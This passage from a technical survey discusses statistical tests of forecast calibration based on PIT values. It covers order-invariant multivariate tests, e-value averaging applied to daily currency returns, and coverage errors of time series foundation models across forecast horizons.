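With the usual decay factor λ of 0.95, all four histograms showed that the normal shape was wrong, and the squared PIT values had a strong positive correlation over time, which suggested that the variances adapted too slowly. Diebold, Hahn and Tay tried other values on the first half of the year and chose 0.83, with which a return loses half its weight in less than 2 hours instead of nearly 7. In the second half of the year, the new value removed most of the dependence, but the shape was still wrong. Recalibrating the forecasts with the PIT values from the first half then improved the histograms substantially.

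The adjustment for the time of day used returns from the whole year, so the second half was not entirely new data. This probably made little difference, because there were only 48 time-of-day factors and 12,575 observations. The plots also examine each of the four series separately, which is a bigger limitation. Suppose a model treats two outputs as independent when they have a correlation of 0.6. If it has the right distribution for each output alone, each of the four series is still uniform and independent over time. The error appears only as a correlation of 0.58 between the two PIT values of the same period.

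### Dependence across outputs and lags

Kheifets uses the stacked sequence to look for both kinds of dependence. His statistic compares the joint distribution of pairs of PIT values with the product r₁r₂, and the paired values can be any number of places apart. With two outputs, values one place apart come either from the two outputs of the same period or from the second output of one period and the first output of the next. Values two places apart come from the same output in neighbouring periods.

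His simulations test a model in which two normal outputs are independent of each other and over time. The rejection rates below are for 100 periods at the 5 per cent level.

| True process | Pooled PIT values | Pairs one place apart | Pairs two places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs correlated at 0.64 | about 5% | almost 80% | about 5% |
| First output depends on its own last value, with coefficient 0.9 | about 5% | about 5% | over 90% |
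| Student t shocks with 5 degrees of freedom | at least 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% |

Neither kind of pair is enough by itself. According to Kheifets, a common approach is to test only whether the PIT values within each period are jointly uniform, but this also misses dependence between periods. With nine outputs, pairs from neighbouring days can be from 1 to 17 places apart, so checking every combination takes 17 statistics. Kheifets adds together the statistics for several distances or takes the largest, and warns that including too many distances reduces power.

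Kheifets's results for Anderson, Athanasopoulos and Vahid's 2007 model of UK output growth and interest rates show why an ordinary correlation check is not enough. Ljung–Box tests, which detect linear correlation over time, did not reject the model, with p-values between 0.31 and 0.68. All the tests based on PIT values rejected it, with p-values of 0.005 or less. These included the pooled test, so the shape of the distribution is probably wrong. Correlation checks are still better at finding linear errors. In simulations of 100 quarters from a version with an extra lag of the interest-rate spread in the growth equation, the one-lag Ljung–Box test rejected the original model 99 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the better of his pair tests.

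Kheifets also tested whether the index order matters by giving the two outputs variances of 1 and 2 and then swapping them. He saw no difference in performance, but his design could not have shown one. The fitted normal model rescales each output by its own estimated spread, so the variances don't affect the scores. The two outputs are otherwise interchangeable in his simulations, so the tests have exactly the same power in either order. With fat-tailed data, the rejection rates for pairs one place apart were 61 per cent in one order and 53 per cent in the other, and that gap must be simulation noise.

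### Choosing the order after seeing the data

A test has the right size in each order separately, but not if the analyst tries several orders and reports the most striking result. Dovern and Manner, in *Order-invariant tests for proper calibration of multivariate density forecasts*, measured how much this matters. They simulated 100 forecasts from a correct normal model and applied three established tests in every possible order. The first test uses the stacked PIT values. The second multiplies together the PIT values of each period, and the third does the same after subtracting 0.5 from each value.

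An analyst who always picked the order with the largest statistic would reject the correct model about 10 per cent of the time with two outputs and more than 50 per cent of the time with six. For the product of centred PIT values, the rate with six outputs is close to 100 per cent. An analyst who wants to defend a model can instead pick the order with the smallest statistic. The two product tests then almost never reject the model, even when the data have fatter tails than it does.

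The same problem appears in real data. Dovern and Manner forecast weekly returns on five national stock indices, which can be ordered in 120 ways. For a normal model tested on data from 2015 to 2018, the p-value of the centred product ranged from below 0.001 to 0.961, depending on the order. For a model with Student t shocks tested on data from 2011 to 2014, the p-value of the plain product ranged from 0.005 to 0.999.

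Fixing the order before seeing the data avoids this, although a fixed order may have low power. An analyst who uses the smallest p-value must correct for the search. Multiplying that p-value by the number of orders tried is always valid. For the observation (1, 0), this raises the p-value from 0.044 to 0.087, so the model passes.

### Statistics that do not depend on the order

Dovern and Manner propose combining the outputs of each period in a way that gives the same number for every order. They start from the sum of squared scores,

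Z² = Σᵢ [Φ⁻¹(uᵢ)]²,

where uᵢ is the PIT value of output i given the outputs before it. For d outputs, Z² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom if the model is right. For a normal model it is the total xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same in every order. For other models it can change with the order, so they add two versions that never do.

- Z²* includes every distinct conditional PIT value. Each output appears once with every possible set of other outputs as its conditioning information, which makes d · 2ᵈ⁻¹ terms.
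- Z²† includes only the PIT value of each output given all the others, which makes d terms.

With nine currencies, Z²* has 2,304 terms and Z²† has 9. In the example with observation (2, 0), Z²* is 2 × 21.05 = 42.1, and Z²† is (−4.13)² + 4.59² = 38.1.

The terms in these sums are dependent, so the sums do not follow a chi-squared distribution. For a normal model, each sum is a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, with weights that come from the correlations between the terms. For other models, the analyst simulates many outcomes from the forecast, computes the sum for each, and finds the share of simulated sums that fall below the observed one. That share is a single PIT value for the whole period. Dovern and Manner then use Neyman's smooth test, which checks the averages of four polynomials in u, to test whether these values are uniform over time.

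The weights explain what the two simpler statistics detect. Let A be the difference between two outputs and B their sum, each divided by its standard deviation under the model. With correlation ρ,

Z² = A² + B², and Z²† = (1 + ρ)A² + (1 − ρ)B².

If the model's correlation is 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.4, the average of A² rises from 1 to 1.2 and the average of B² falls from 1 to 0.93, so the two changes partly cancel in Z². They cancel less in Z²†, which gives A² three times the weight of B².

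The simulated power follows this pattern. The table is for four outputs, 200 forecasts, and a normal model with standard deviations of 1 and correlations of 0.5.

| Error in the model | Stacked PIT values | Product of PIT values | Z² | Z²* | Z²† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviations are 1.1 | 86% | 44% | 89% | 88% | 82% |
| True correlations are 0.4 | 38% | 11% | 43% | 51% | 69% |
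| Student t distribution, 8 degrees of freedom | 56% | 25% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Volatility changes over time | 49% | 32% | 62% | 62% | 55% |

The new tests need a fairly long series when the analyst has to allow for fitted parameters and dependence over time. For six outputs and a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the tests based on the three sums reject at least 99.7 per cent of the time with 200 forecasts, but less than 1 per cent of the time with 50. Stacking the PIT values does only slightly better with 50 forecasts, rejecting 8 per cent of the time.

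Squaring the scores also discards their signs. Suppose the model treats two standard normal outputs as independent, but they actually always have the same sign and only their sizes are independent. Their correlation is then 0.64, yet all three sums have exactly the distribution that the model implies. No test based on the sums can detect the error, however long the series, but a test on Kheifets's pairs one place apart would.

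### Averaging over random orders

Pournaderi keeps the order-dependent tests but applies them in many orders at once. The method tests a single vector, such as one day's currency returns. It has four steps:

1. Draw M orders at random, without looking at the data. Pournaderi uses 12.
2. Compute the scores in each order, and turn them into one e-value per order.
3. Average the e-values.
4. Find the threshold for rejection by simulating from the model.

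The e-value for one order is the average of exp(−τ²/2) · cosh(τz) over all the scores z and over τ = 1, 2 and 3. Small values of τ suit moderate scores, and large values extreme ones. The test is two-sided because cosh(τz) is the same for z and −z. It needs to be two-sided because reordering the outputs can move the evidence from one tail to the other. If a one-sided Simes test is run on 20 outputs and one of them is shifted away from the tested tail, the rejection rate drops to about 4.75 per cent, below the nominal 5, and stays there however large the shift becomes.

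For the observation (2, 0), the e-values are about 270 in one order and 990 in the other, and their average is about 630. The average is a valid e-value even though both numbers come from the same observation, because if each has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average. If evidence is measured by the logarithm of the e-value, averaging also gives more evidence than choosing an order at random, which is on average equivalent to an e-value of about 520, the geometric mean of the two. The gain is larger when the orders disagree more, and zero when the outputs are independent, because then every order gives the same scores.

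Most of this advantage is lost with the usual threshold of 20. In Pournaderi's simulations with a fitted covariance matrix, the averaged e-value exceeded 20 for only 0.1 per cent of observations from a correct model. Step 4 replaces 20 with a threshold that gives a size of about 5 per cent. For a fitted covariance, Pournaderi uses the conditional PIT in each order and refits the covariance in every simulated dataset. Across a range of settings, the sizes were between 4.2 and 6.0 per cent.

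Two standard tests avoid choosing an order. The chi-squared test uses the total xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is Z² for a normal model. The symmetric-root test multiplies the observation by Σ^(−1/2), which adjusts each output for all the others at once, and then applies a Simes test to the results. Pournaderi compared the two tests on ten outputs with correlations of 0.5 and a known covariance, holding the total size of the error fixed.

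| Test | One output shifted | All outputs shifted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged e-value, 12 orders | 73% | 66% |
| Same e-value in one random order | 70% | 57% |
| Symmetric-root | 72% | 38% |
| Chi-squared | 63% | 63% |

The expected scores explain these numbers. When one output is shifted, the symmetric root puts 95 per cent of the total squared shift on that output, which suits a test for a single large score. When all ten are shifted, it spreads the total evenly, and each expected score is only 1.1. The Rosenblatt transform gives the first output an expected score of 2.6, whose square is 55 per cent of the total. The chi-squared test depends only on the total, so its power is the same with either method.

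Pournaderi reports that pooling orders adds 3 to 6 percentage points of power over a Simes test in a single random order when the error is sparse (confined to one or a few outputs), and up to 17 points when it is dense (affecting all outputs). Part of the gain comes from replacing the Simes test with an e-value. In the table, averaging alone adds 2.5 points for the sparse error and 9.5 for the dense one. The sparse gain also rises with the correlation between outputs, from about 2 points at a correlation of 0.2 to 6 points at 0.8.

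The averaged e-value performs slightly worse than the symmetric-root test in one situation, when a single output is shifted and the covariance is estimated from a small sample. In the detailed results, the deficit is at most 0.6 percentage points with up to eight training observations per output, while Pournaderi's summary gives a limit of 2 points. This small deficit is worthwhile because the averaged e-value avoids the symmetric-root test's weakness against dense errors. The evidence is fairly narrow because these experiments cover only normal models with wrong means, nearly all with the same correlation between every pair of outputs.

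Twelve orders give nearly all the gain in power, but the result for an individual observation can still depend on which twelve the computer draws. Two independent sets of twelve led to different decisions for 2.9 per cent of observations with a sparse error and 6.2 per cent with a dense one, compared with 12.1 and 18.4 per cent when using a single order. An analyst should therefore fix the random seed in advance and report it, since trying several seeds would again allow the order to be chosen after seeing the data.

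### Nine currencies, 2016 to 2025

The currency study uses daily exchange rates against the dollar for the euro, yen, pound, Swiss franc, two Scandinavian currencies, and the Canadian, Australian and New Zealand dollars. At the start of each year, Pournaderi fits a normal distribution to the previous year's returns, about 250 days of data, and keeps it fixed for the next twelve months. Each of the 2,497 days from 2016 to 2025 is a separate test of that year's forecast.

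If the model were right, about 5 per cent of days would fail each year. In the calm years of 2017, 2021, 2023 and 2024, the rates were 6, 3, 8 and 5 per cent. They were 14 per cent in 2016, 32 per cent in 2020, 55 per cent in 2022 and 17 per cent in 2025. The largest e-values fall on days with well-known shocks:

| Date | Event | Averaged e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2016 | Result of the Brexit referendum; the pound fell 8% | about 10²⁰ |
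| 20 December 2022 | Bank of Japan unexpectedly loosened its control of bond yields | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 18, 20 and 23 March 2020 | Rush for dollars at the start of the pandemic | 5 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |

The next two dates are 16 June 2022, when the Swiss National Bank unexpectedly raised interest rates alongside a large US increase, and 4 April 2025, during the turmoil over US tariffs.

Testing 2,497 days at the 5 per cent level would produce about 125 false alarms even for a perfect model. To get a shorter list, Pournaderi flags the k days with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least 2,497/(0.1 · k). This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged days to at most 10 per cent, even if the days are dependent. The procedure flags 78 days, each with an e-value of at least 320. A stricter version allows for estimation error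 by testing whether the day's returns could come from the same normal population as the previous year's. It flags 62 of those 78 days.

Averaging over orders did not noticeably change how often the test rejected. The difference from a single random order was 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. Most days were either so extreme that any order would reject or so ordinary that none would. Averaging still helps because the result no longer depends on an arbitrary ordering of the currencies. The many rejections are unsurprising, because volatility changes within a year and a fixed covariance matrix cannot track those changes. An updating model like RiskMetrics would be a harder test of the method.

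The 3 per cent rate in 2021 may also be a sign of error, because the forecasts for that year came from the turbulent returns of 2020 and were probably too wide. Testing one day at a time has almost no power to detect this. For a single output with half the assumed standard deviation, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects only about one day in 11,000. An analyst could instead convert each day's Z² to a PIT value and test the whole year's values for uniformity, as Dovern and Manner do. If the forecasts were too wide, too many values would be close to zero.

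## Time series foundation models: errors across the forecast horizon

A time series foundation model is a neural network trained on a large collection of series from many fields so that it can forecast a new series without further fitting. It takes recent values, called the context, and forecasts the next H values, such as hourly traffic speeds for the next two days. Like the nine currency returns, these H values need a joint distribution, but they are already ordered by time. The Rosenblatt transform therefore applies directly if the model gives a joint distribution, but many of these models give only a separate distribution for each future step.

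### What the models output

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the models into four groups by their output.

| Output | What the user gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric density | parameters of a Student t distribution or a mixture for each step | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.x, Toto 1.0 |
| Probabilities over bins | a probability for each of a fixed set of intervals | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
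| Quantiles | the forecast's value at a few fixed levels, such as 10%, 20%, …, 90% | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM |
| Sampled paths | random draws of the whole future path | Sundial, TimeDiT |

Whether a model defines a joint distribution depends on how it connects the steps. Chronos-T5 draws a value for the first step, adds it to the context and then forecasts the second step. The chain rule combines these conditional distributions into a joint distribution, and an analyst can evaluate each conditional at the observed values. Sundial draws whole paths, so it also defines a joint distribution, but it has no formula for it. A model that draws each step separately from its own density also defines a joint distribution, in which the steps are independent given the context.

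Separate quantiles for each step do not define a joint distribution. Suppose the quantiles for each of two future steps are those of a standard normal distribution. The steps could be independent, or they could be jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. If the first value turns out to be 2, the median of the second is 0 if the steps are independent and 1.8 if they are correlated. The Rosenblatt transform needs the distribution of the second value given the first, so an analyst cannot compute the transform from these quantiles alone.

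### Three calibration errors

What an analyst can check for every type of model is each step's own distribution, which the 14-model study does at the nine levels τ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Let pₕ(τ) be the share of outcomes at step h that fall at or below the predicted τ-quantile. This is the share of step-h PIT values at or below τ, so it should equal τ. The study defines three errors:

- pooled error: the average over τ of |(1/H) · Σₕ pₕ(τ) − τ|
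- per-horizon error: the average over τ and h of |pₕ(τ) − τ|
- quantile-conditioned error: the average over τ and h of E|P(Yₕ ≤ q | q) − τ|, where q is the predicted τ-quantile for step h.

For example, suppose 90 per cent of outcomes at the first step and 70 per cent at the second fall below the predicted 80 per cent quantile. At this level the pooled error is zero and the per-horizon error is 10 percentage points. The third error also groups forecasts by their predicted quantile, so errors for high and low predictions cannot cancel. Requiring this error to be zero is stricter than probabilistic calibration but weaker than auto-calibration, which conditions on the whole forecast distribution. Each error in the list is at least as large as the one before it, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values.

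The study tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark that covers energy, traffic, weather, health, sales and other fields. It did not train any of the models on these datasets. The table gives average errors in percentage points for seven of the models.

| Model | Output | Pooled | Per-horizon | Quantile-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
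| Moirai-MoE-Base | density | 5.3 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial-Base | sampled paths | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The per-horizon error was larger than the pooled error in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset, and by 40 per cent on average. A high share is expected, because the per-horizon error can never be smaller than the pooled error, and chance variation between steps makes it larger even for a perfect model. The study therefore resampled whole series to test whether each difference was larger than chance would produce. The difference was significant in 82 per cent of the combinations where the test was possible. The test assumes that different series are independent, which is doubtful for traffic sensors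 in the same city, so the true share may be lower.

The quantile-conditioned error is higher still, but this further increase includes more noise because the study has to estimate a curve for each step and level. Correcting for this noise shrinks the increase by roughly half to three-quarters, depending on the model. The increase was significant in 65 per cent of combinations. The estimate also assumes that coverage rises with the predicted value, so it can miss other patterns.

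Sundial's errors are large by any of these measures. Its 80 per cent intervals cover only 40 per cent of outcomes. Raising the number of sampled paths from 100 to 500 changed the errors by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the number of paths does not explain them.

In Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, coverage errors at different horizons largely cancel when pooled. The pooled error is 0.8 percentage points, but the per-horizon error is 9.8. Coverage rises and falls with the time of day, and is wrong by as much as 38 points at some of the 48 steps. The pooled error can therefore greatly understate the error that affects someone planning a journey for a particular hour.

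Errors in high predictions also cancel errors in low ones. When the same model predicts pollution peaks, 27 per cent of outcomes fall below its 10 per cent quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicts congestion, 29 per cent of traffic speeds exceed its 90 per cent quantile. In both cases the forecasts are too far from normal conditions.

Some of the measured error comes from the method. Solar power at night is always zero, so every quantile of a perfect forecast is zero and every outcome counts as covered. The average error over the nine levels is then 50 percentage points. A randomized PIT would avoid this. But such datasets have little effect on the overall averages. Excluding every configuration with more than 5 per cent of its outcomes at a single value only reduced the average difference between the second and third errors from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

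### Recalibration by relabelling quantiles

A user can correct a forecast without retraining the model by relabelling its quantiles. The user chooses an increasing function g and reports the model's g(τ)-quantile as the new τ-quantile. For daily traffic speeds in Seattle, Chronos-2's 90 per cent intervals covered 77 per cent of outcomes. Replacing the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles with the model's 2.1 and 97.5 per cent quantiles, which were chosen using earlier data, raised coverage of later outcomes to 91 per cent.

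The 14-model study fitted one such function for each model and dataset on the earliest 20 per cent of forecasts and tested it on the rest. It used the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecasts. On average, the pooled error fell by 37 per cent, the per-horizon error by 19 per cent and the quantile-conditioned error by 15 per cent. The correction reduced the per-horizon error in 62 per cent of combinations. Models with large overall errors improved most. The pooled error fell by 51 to 62 per cent for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, compared with 9 to 24 per cent for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

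The pooled error fell by 67 per cent when the fitting forecasts were chosen at random, compared with 37 per cent when they were the earliest ones. The difference probably reflects changes over time, which a random split hides because the fitting data come from the same periods as the test data. The 37 per cent figure is the better guide for a user, who has only past data to fit on.

Four standard fitting methods performed almost equally because they all estimate the same coverage curve. They differed only outside the fitted range, for instance when a function fitted on the 10 to 90 per cent quantiles was used to correct a 1 per cent quantile. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, worked best there.

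A theorem in the study explains why the gains shrink from one error to the next. It has three parts:

1. If pooled coverage changes continuously with the level, some function g reduces the pooled error to zero.
2. No function g can reduce the per-horizon error below half the original difference between the per-horizon and pooled errors.
3. In some cases, every g that removes the pooled error raises the quantile-conditioned error by almost 50 percentage points.

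The second part holds because one function moves the coverage of every step in the same direction. In the earlier example, coverage at the 80 per cent level was 90 per cent for the first step and 70 per cent for the second. Choosing a higher quantile can bring the second step up to 80 per cent, but the first stays at 90 per cent or more, so the average error is at least 5 points, half the original 10. For Moirai-Small's hourly traffic forecasts, recalibration raised the per-horizon error on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Using a separate function for each step would remove this limit, but each would have less data to learn from.

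The third part is less worrying than it sounds, because most of the increase is error that the measure missed before the correction. The proof uses two types of situation in which the model predicts the same median. Outcomes always fall below that median in one type and almost never in the other. The quantile-conditioned error is small at first because the predicted median does not distinguish the two types. Relabelling replaces the median with another quantile, which differs between the types, so the measure then detects the error. The forecasts were nearly as wrong in each type before the correction.

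### An earlier, more favourable study

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) concluded that foundation models are generally well calibrated. They tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong on six datasets: online reviews, shop sales, glucose levels, heart rates, crime reports and patents. Each forecast covered 64 steps. The pooled error was between 1.2 and 7.7 percentage points on five datasets and between 15 and 26 on patents, where every model was overconfident. On the other five, the intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide.

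The two studies mostly agree on the pooled error. In the earlier study, its average over the six datasets was 5.6 points for TiRex and 5.8 for Chronos-Bolt. In the later study, the pooled error was about 5 points for both models. Adler and colleagues regarded errors below about 5 points as good. They did not measure the quantile-conditioned error, but they plotted the error against the number of steps ahead and found that it generally grew with each step but often stayed near or below 5 points.

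They also found the foundation models much better calibrated than ARIMA, a standard family of linear time series models, but this comparison is doubtful. On independent standard normal noise, a correctly fitted ARIMA model should give almost perfect intervals, but theirs gave intervals about twice as wide as they should have been. The model was fitted to more than a thousand observations, so estimation error cannot explain the extra width. The software probably computed the ARIMA quantiles incorrectly.

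Adler and colleagues trained new output layers for the same networks to see whether the type of output matters. Layers that output quantiles, Student t distributions or mixtures had similar errors. Layers that output normal distributions did worse, with intervals that were too wide.

### Forecasts longer than the model's block length

Many models forecast a limited number of steps at a time, often 64, and must reuse their own forecasts to go further. Adler and colleagues compared ways to do this for 256-step forecasts. The simplest method adds the median forecast for the first block of steps to the context, as if it had been observed, and then forecasts the next block.

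Feeding a model's median forecast back in as if it were a real observation discards the uncertainty that has built up. Suppose the series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent standard normal shock. The true distribution 65 steps ahead has a standard deviation of √65, about 8.1. If a model has the correct one-step distribution but treats its median for step 64 as observed, its forecast for step 65 has a standard deviation of 1, so its 80 per cent interval covers about 13 per cent of outcomes.

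Moirai 2.0 uses a branching method instead. It extends the context in nine ways, one for each predicted quantile, and forecasts the next block from each. It then reduces the resulting 81 values per step to nine quantiles. The trajectory method draws a random value for each step in the block, adds the draws to the context and forecasts the next block. It repeats this process many times (100 in these experiments) and takes quantiles across the resulting paths.

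Both methods were overconfident, especially with shorter blocks. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the coverage of the branching method's intervals was often at least 15 percentage points too low. One likely reason is that the nine quantiles leave out the tails. For a standard normal distribution, the nine quantiles from 10 to 90 per cent have a variance of 0.60 instead of 1, so the forecasts lose some spread at every new block. The trajectory method was generally better calibrated. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feeding forecasts back in, also tended to be better calibrated.

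### A random walk that passes at every step

Both studies test the distribution of each step separately, and the 14-model study lists this among its main limitations. A random walk with two steps is enough to show what such tests miss. Starting from zero,

Y₁ = e₁ and Y₂ = e₁ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal shocks. Suppose a model gives the correct distributions N(0, 1) for Y₁ and N(0, 2) for Y₂, but treats the two steps as independent.

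The PIT values Φ(Y₁) and Φ(Y₂/√2) are each exactly uniform. The pooled and per-horizon errors are zero, and so is the quantile-conditioned error, because each step's forecast is the true distribution given the context. But Y₁ and Y₂ have a correlation of 1/√2, about 0.71. By the formula for normal variables derived earlier, their PIT values have a correlation of

(6/π) · arcsin(0.71/2) ≈ 0.69.

If the model were correct, this correlation would be zero. With only 20 independent paths, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±0.44 about 5 per cent of the time, so a test of the correlation would usually reject the model.

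The error affects any quantity that combines several steps. The total Y₁ + Y₂ has a variance of 5, but the model gives it a variance of 3, so the model's 80 per cent interval for the total covers only 68 per cent of outcomes. The change Y₂ − Y₁ has a variance of 1, but the model gives it a variance of 3, so its 80 per cent interval covers 97 per cent. The error grows with the length of the path. Over 48 steps, the true standard deviation of the total is 5.7 times the model's, and the 80 per cent interval covers only 18 per cent of outcomes. A power company that used such a forecast to plan two days of fuel purchases would run short far too often, even though the forecast for each hour was correct.

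### The joint test

The Rosenblatt transform detects this error by conditioning each step on the context and the values observed before that step. If the model's joint distribution is correct, the resulting PIT values v₁, …, v_H are independent and uniform.

Suppose the random walk takes the values 1.5 and 1.8. The correct model gives v₁ = Φ(1.5) = 0.93. It then centres its distribution for the second step on 1.5, so v₂ = Φ(1.8 − 1.5) = 0.62. The model with independent steps ignores the first value and gives v₂ = Φ(1.8/√2) = 0.90. Over many paths, v₁ and v₂ are independent under the correct model and have a correlation of 0.69 under the other model.

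The test requires conditioning each step on the earlier ones. If the analyst instead used the separate distributions N(0, 1) and N(0, 2) for the correct model, its PIT values would also have a correlation of 0.69. That correlation is evidence against a model only if the model treats the steps as independent. If a model outputs only quantiles for each step, the correlation is not evidence for or against it.

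The test is straightforward for a model like Chronos-T5. The analyst adds each observed value to the context, takes the probabilities for the next step and computes a randomized PIT. The PIT is randomized because the model's predictions are discrete, with values grouped into 4,096 bins. Models that only produce samples need other methods, because the analyst cannot read the conditional distribution directly.

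An analyst can also add each observed value to a quantile model's context and request a new one-step forecast. The nine quantiles define ten intervals, and if the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes should fall in each interval with equal probability and independently across steps. However, this tests the one-step forecasts and not the 48-step forecast issued at the start, which could be wrong even if every one-step forecast is right. The trajectory method turns quantiles into sampled paths, but it draws the values within each block from separate distributions, and the quantiles contain no information about how those values depend on each other.

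### Overlapping forecasts

A different problem arises when a forecaster issues an h-step forecast every period, because the errors of overlapping forecasts tend to be correlated. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, gives the example of inflation forecasts made in January for July and in February for August. If inflation in July is far above the January forecast, inflation in August will probably also be above the February forecast, since most of the shocks that raised inflation by July came after both forecasts and affect both outcomes.

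For two-step forecasts of the random walk, one forecast error is eₜ₋₁ + eₜ and the next is eₜ + eₜ₊₁. They share one of their two shocks, so their correlation is 0.5, and the correlation of their PIT values is 0.48. Errors two periods apart share no shocks and are independent. In general, PIT values from correct h-step forecasts that use all available information can be dependent only when they are fewer than h periods apart.

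Ignoring this dependence makes false rejections common. If the random walk is forecast 12 months ahead every month, the average of a long series of PIT values has about 11.7 times the variance it would have if the values were independent. Twenty years of monthly forecasts give 240 PIT values, but their average is only about as precise as the average of 20 independent ones.

### Splitting the forecasts into h sub-series

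Diebold and colleagues suggest dividing the PIT values into h sub-series. The first contains values 1, 1 + h, 1 + 2h and so on, and the second 2, 2 + h, 2 + 2h and so on. If the forecasts are correct, the values within each sub-series are independent and uniform. The analyst tests each sub-series at level α/h and rejects the forecasts if any test is significant.

By the Bonferroni bound, the probability of rejecting correct forecasts is at most h · α/h = α, however strongly the sub-series depend on each other. The scheme loses a lot of power when data are scarce. In the example with 240 monthly forecasts, there are 12 sub-series of 20 values, and each is tested at a level of about 0.4 per cent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then rejects only if the gap in at least one sub-series reaches about 0.38, compared with 0.09 for 240 independent values. Diebold and colleagues accepted that the scheme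 is inefficient, but expected the loss to be unimportant for the very large datasets in finance.

The e-values of Arnold and colleagues use the same split. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) apply them to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. They call forecasts at horizon h calibrated if each PIT value is uniform given all those at least h periods earlier, so closer values may depend on each other in any way. For continuous monitoring of 12-month forecasts, the threshold for rejection rises from 20 to about 135. They still found strong evidence against several Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast many economic series together. These models were overconfident, especially during the global financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic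 in the euro area.

### Knüppel's raw-moment test

Knüppel keeps all the PIT values together and allows for their dependence in the test statistic. The test has four steps:

1. Rescale each PIT value to sₜ = √12 · (uₜ − ½). If uₜ is uniform, the averages of s, s², s³ and s⁴ should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8.
2. Put the differences between the actual averages and these values in a vector D.
3. Estimate the long-run covariance matrix Ω of the four powers. This adds their covariances across time to the ordinary covariances, so it measures how much the averages really vary.
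4. Compute T · DᵀΩ⁻¹D, where T is the number of forecasts, and reject if it exceeds 9.49, the 5 per cent critical value of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom.

The first average alone illustrates the effect of step 3. For two-step forecasts of the random walk, the long-run variance of s is 1 + 2 · 0.48 = 1.96 instead of 1, so the average of 100 values has a standard deviation of 0.14. A test that assumed independence would use 0.10.

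If the PIT values are symmetric around ½, the long-run covariances between odd and even powers are zero. Knüppel recommends setting them to zero in the estimate, which improved size and power in the simulations. The version of the test with all four powers rejected correct forecasts at most 7.3 per cent of the time at a nominal 5 per cent. With 50 observations and strong dependence, the rate was often below 1 per cent. Converting the PIT values to a normal scale before testing works badly, because fourth powers of normal values vary so much. With 200 observations, the tests that used these fourth powers had sizes between 13 and 35 per cent.

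Many economists had instead used a version of the Berkowitz test that checks only the mean and variance and leaves the correlation free. This version still assumes that each value depends on the previous one, with dependence fading gradually, whereas the dependence from overlapping forecasts stops after h − 1 periods. In one such case its size was 2.3 per cent even in very large samples. It was often the most powerful test for a wrong mean or variance, but Knüppel's test with four powers detected more kinds of error. No test did well with little data and strong dependence. With 50 observations, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and a forecast mean wrong by half a standard deviation, the best test rejected the forecast only 11 per cent of the time.

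Knüppel's test uses only the pooled PIT values, so the constant standard normal forecast for the series with autocorrelation 0.8 passes at any horizon. For two-step forecasts, a correlation test on the two sub-series would reject it. Values two periods apart have a correlation of 0.64, so consecutive PIT values within each sub-series have a correlation of 0.62. With correct forecasts, that correlation would be zero.

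## Simulation-trained and flow models: calibration for each input

Many models condition on an external input, such as an image, a measurement or a prompt, and users need the forecast to be calibrated for their own input. In a time series, the model forecasts each value and then uses the observed value to forecast the next, so the Rosenblatt transform also covers the information the forecasts are based on. It doesn't cover an external input, because the model never forecasts that input.

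Neural posterior estimation is a good case for studying this problem. A scientist has a simulator that turns parameters θ into data x, for instance the orientation of a galaxy into a telescope image, and wants to infer θ from x. The scientist repeatedly draws θ from a prior distribution and runs the simulator to get x, then trains a network on the pairs (θ, x). For any x, the network gives a distribution q(θ | x), which should match the true posterior p(θ | x). New test pairs are easy to simulate, but each x comes with only one true θ.

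### A model that ignores its input

Suppose θ is standard normal and the simulator adds standard normal noise, so x = θ + e. The posterior is then N(x/2, 1/2). A network that has learned nothing from x always returns the prior, N(0, 1). Its PIT value is Φ(θ), and because the simulated parameters are independent draws from the prior, the PIT values are independent and uniform. The network therefore passes the standard test however many simulations the analyst runs. But when x is 2, the posterior probability that θ is positive is 92 per cent, and the network gives 50 per cent.

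This is consistent with the result that PIT values are independent and uniform only if the data follow the reference law, because the data here are the parameters θ₁, θ₂, …, which follow the law that the network gives them. The network's error is in how θ depends on x, but the analyst transformed only θ. If the analyst transforms x first, using its distribution under the simulator, N(0, 2), and then θ, the PIT values of x and θ have a correlation of 0.69, the same as for the two steps of the random walk. With the correct posterior, the correlation would be zero.

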